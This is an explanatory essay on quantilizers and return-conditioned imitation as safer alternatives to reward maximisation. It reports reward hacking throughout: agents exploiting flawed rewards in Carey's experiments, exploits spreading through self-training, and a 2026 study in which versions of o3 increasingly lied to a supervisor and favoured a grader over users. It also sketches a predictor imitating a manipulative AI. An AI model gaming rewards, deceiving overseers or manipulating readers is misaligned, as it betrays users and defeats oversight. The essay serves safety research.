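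*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because any gain in power brings a matching increase in danger. A commenter accepts this trade-off but replies that the point is to be safer than a maximiser, not safer than the underlying model. The bound is an advantage over a maximiser, which may choose the harmful action every time, however rare it was in the data.

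### An agent can copy actions but not luck

The bound describes the selected trajectories. An agent that imitates them in a stochastic environment may behave quite differently.

Suppose drivers deliver packages in a city. On 90% of trips they take the main road and never arrive early. On the other 10% they take a short cut. It is clear half the time, and when it is clear they always arrive early. When it is jammed, 99 drivers in 100 wait and arrive late, while one drives along the pavement and arrives early.

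About 5% of all trips arrive early, and one trip in 2,000 involves driving on the pavement. By the bound, at most 1% of early trips should involve driving on the pavement, and the rate in the selected data is exactly 1%.

An agent commanded to arrive early always takes the short cut, because every early trip in its training data did. Half the time it meets a jam there. The only drivers who met a jam and still arrived early drove on the pavement, so the agent does the same on half of its trips.

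The mathematics shows where the guarantee breaks. Let E stand for an early arrival and hₜ for the history before step t. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on E multiplies the probability of each action by P(E | hₜ, aₜ) / P(E | hₜ). For a whole trajectory, the factor is

∏ P(E | hₜ, aₜ) / P(E | hₜ).

In a deterministic environment, the history and the action determine what happens next, so the numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next. With a fixed starting state, the remaining product is at most 1/P(E), or about 20 here. In a stochastic environment, bad luck after an action can lower the probability of E, so the terms no longer cancel and the product can exceed that limit. In the example, the first choice contributes a factor of 10 and the second a factor of 100, so driving on the pavement becomes 1,000 times as likely.

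The bound still holds when the agent makes only one decision, even if the result depends on chance, because bad luck cannot affect a later choice. It also holds if the quantilizer ranks whole policies by expected return and picks one of the best, as Carey's theory requires for tasks with many steps. The driver's recordings contain trips rather than policies, so someone would have to estimate which policy each trip came from. Commands for expected returns, such as ESPER's, are a step in this direction. An operator could also lower the command after bad luck. A delivery agent told that arriving late is now acceptable would wait in the jam, as nearly all the drivers did.

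### Can training make an exploit normal?

Imitation limits the agent to what people can do, so researchers may let it practise and add its own episodes to the training data, as the online decision transformer does. Those episodes can change which behaviour counts as normal.

An exploit may start in only one episode in 10,000, but in the worst case every episode that uses it ranks in the top 5%. If the agent retrains on that top 5% after each round of practice, the exploit's share of the agent's behaviour can grow 20-fold per round. One proposed safeguard is to draw half of the training data from humans. The table shows the exploit's share with and without this safeguard.

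| Round of training | Only the agent's newest episodes | Half human data |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 (human data only) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 21% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Using human data for half of the training set slows the exploit's growth but doesn't stop it. In this example, the growth would stop only if the agent's own episodes made up less than 5% of the data, the same fraction that the command selects. If they made up 2.5%, the exploit would level off at about 0.4% of the agent's behaviour. However, such a small share would also slow any useful improvement.

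Defenders of online imitation rely more on people noticing the exploit while it is rare. They expect new behaviour to spread gradually, giving people time to score it lower. The online decision transformer replaces its stored episodes one at a time, so behaviour would change more slowly than in the table.

Critics reply that one successful exploit may be enough to change what an agent aims for. If returns have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15 and an exploit then earns 10,000, a capable network could revise its estimate of what returns are possible and aim for 10,000 from then on. It might also learn of an exploit from a written description, without having tried it. A network that plans could also use an exploit to meet a modest target, by taking control of the score and stopping it at that target.

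The defenders reply that the network learns to imitate past episodes with a given return, and the loss does not reward it for achieving that return. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 episodes, and one of the 500 in the top 5% uses the exploit. A network that always used the exploit would predict the actions in the other 499 badly, so training should raise the exploit's probability only a little. The program also calculates the top 5% from the buffer, so the network's return estimates do not affect the command.

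This answer is convincing for a well-fitted network with a percentile command, but other ways of setting commands give less protection. If the command is the highest return so far, the exploit is the only example to follow, so one success is enough. The commands would also rise sharply under the original rule from upside-down reinforcement learning. If 99 of the 100 best episodes earned 130 and the exploit earned 10,000, their mean would be about 229 and their standard deviation about 982. The next commands would fall between 229 and 1,211, where the agent has no examples.

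### When a high score is a warning sign

The highest scores may be the least trustworthy. Suppose that honest work scores above 95 once in 1,000 attempts and above 99 once in 100,000, while cheating happens once in 10,000 attempts and always scores above 99. An agent commanded to score above 95 would then cheat about 9% of the time, and one commanded to score above 99 would cheat about 91% of the time.

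Language models face this problem when a learned reward model supplies the score. A common method, best-of-N, samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Much like a quantilizer, it can make a rare response at most N times as likely. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual responses. A developer could apply the same penalty before labelling data for a command-conditioned policy, so that the policy does not learn to treat responses with doubtful scores as excellent.

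Hubinger and colleagues consider a different inference from high scores. They discuss language models that predict what text would appear in the world, given some condition. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from excellent human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. A model that has to continue such a game would therefore imitate a computer.

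The same could happen with a request for research far better than people can produce. The most likely author of such work may be another AI system, and there is no guarantee that this system shares the aims of the predictor's users. In the worst case, the predictor would produce the output of an AI trying to manipulate its readers. This would be dangerous even if the predictor were not superhuman, just as a person doing their best to imitate a malicious AI would be a bad adviser. It becomes more likely as the training data include more AI-written text.

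This argument applies to models that learned from a wide range of sources. A small network trained only on recordings of one robot has no other source to imitate. The argument also assumes that a trained language model still works mainly as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain after reinforcement learning.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" suggests asking for less. A developer could try increasingly ambitious requests, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a higher request adds risk but no ability. The paper suggests decision transformers could help with this because the user can set an exact return. But it warns that a careless user could request a return far higher than any the model has seen, which would make a decision transformer more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning. It still considers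 careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

### Choosing the score is not choosing the method

A return command doesn't specify how to earn the return, so even a perfectly obedient agent could earn a modest 60 points through careful work or a small fraud. If the recordings contain both methods, the agent will use each as often as it appears among the trajectories that earned 60. Lower commands are therefore not always safer, and the lowest returns often come from crashes or deliberate mistakes.

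Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training a language model to be helpful. The model could learn to write as a helpful AI or as one that pretends to be, and both could score equally well in training.

Some researchers build agents that aim for a target without imitating anyone. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that meets targets for several quantities on average. When there is only one quantity, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could achieve from each state and after each action. The target is a range of acceptable totals. After choosing an action, the algorithm shifts this range to fit what is then achievable, and narrows it if necessary.

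Many different policies can meet the same target, so the designer can choose a safer one, such as a policy with few side effects. This choice takes into account how the agent reaches the target as well as the score it gets. Choosing at random would be less reassuring, because harmful policies may not be rare. Since the agent doesn't imitate people, its only protection against strange solutions is the safety criteria that someone thought to include. The algorithm also depends on accurate value estimates.

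Evidence about target-seeking agents is still preliminary. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* adapted Q-learning to aim for a chosen expected return, and its results were promising in bandit tasks but weaker in other tasks. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced small grid worlds that test whether agents can pursue bounded objectives, much as an animal needs enough food rather than as much as possible.

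*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows what can happen when the target is too high. For its agent, an action's value is its share of past trials multiplied by how far its average reward is above the target (negative if below). If an action beats the target, choosing it more often raises its value, so the agent settles on it. If every action falls short, choosing any of them more often lowers its value, so the agent never settles. With a target of 0.9 and two actions that average 0.5 and 0.6, it would keep choosing the worse one about 43% of the time. A robot that kept experimenting like this could be dangerous, even though the behavior is harmless in a bandit problem.

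### Who may set the command?

Anyone who controls the command may be able to bring back bad behaviour from the training data, for instance by asking a language model for low harmlessness. The developer, the company that runs the system and the people who use it may want different things from it.

The developer could set a permitted range of commands and let others choose within it. The developer could base the upper limit on the quantilizer bound. If the program rejects any command that fewer than 1% of the recorded trajectories satisfied, no behaviour in the selected data can be more than 100 times as common as in the full data. A lower limit would block requests for deliberately poor work, although a company that wants a weak game opponent would need an exception.

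These limits work only if users cannot get around them. When the command is part of the prompt, a user may be able to write another one. A separate command channel makes this harder, but someone who has the model's weights can bypass any program that enforces the limits. Deleting the labels for bad behaviour does not remove what the network learned from it. The safest option may be to leave the worst examples out of the training data, though the network would then miss anything useful it could have learned from them.

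### What experiments show

Carey ran the most direct test of whether selecting high-scoring human behaviour prevents reward hacking. In each of three simulated tasks, the agent received a flawed reward while the researcher also measured true performance:

| Task | Reward the agent received | How reinforcement learning exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
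| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

People recorded 901 attempts at Mountain Car, several thousand at Hopper and 380 games of pinball. The quantilizers were a form of filtered cloning, because they copied only the attempts that scored highest on the flawed reward. They had better true performance than reinforcement learning on all three tasks.

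The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. On Hopper, the quantilizer that copied the top 1% did much better than an agent that copied everything, but those that copied larger shares of the data gained little. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks, including Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Most of the protection against reward hacking therefore seems to have come from imitating people, and selecting high scores sometimes reduced that protection.

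*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about reward-seeking, the risk that commands are supposed to avoid. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. It is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, and measured how differently the copies behaved.

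They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by lying. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
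| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, another model's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that encouraged reward hacking.

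These results support the worry about ordinary reinforcement learning, but they do not show that commands would avoid the problem. A network that learns to write a response for each possible score has to learn what the grader rewards, and a command for the top score tells it to use that knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning a model on its own high-reward outputs to be essentially the same as applying the reinforcement learning update directly. A fair test would train two models on the same tasks, one by reinforcement learning and one with score commands, and apply Højmark's method to both. It should also compare high commands with mid-range ones.

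Advocates of online imitation have proposed several other tests. In one, people would demonstrate safe behaviour in small grid worlds where an agent could cheat, for instance by putting a bucket over its head so that every tomato plant looks watered. The agent would then practise while researchers recorded whether cheating spread suddenly or gradually. Another test would optimise text summaries against a fixed reward model and measure how soon people stop liking the results. A third would check whether an agent discovers a known bug in Qbert that gives unlimited points.

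Carey's experiments come closest to the first of these, but his agents learned from a fixed dataset and never practised. Quark comes closest to the second. It trained repeatedly against an automatic toxicity score, but it did not measure whether people's opinion of the text fell as training continued. Decision transformers have played Qbert many times, but their scores alone do not show whether they used the bug. Nobody appears to have tested how fast a single exploit spreads once an agent trains on its own episodes, which is where the defenders and critics most clearly disagree.

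One difficulty is finding a trustworthy base distribution. If recordings include scores, an approximate quantilizer can be built simply by copying the best few percent. But most text has no scores, and much of it describes or contains behaviour that nobody would want an agent to copy. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.
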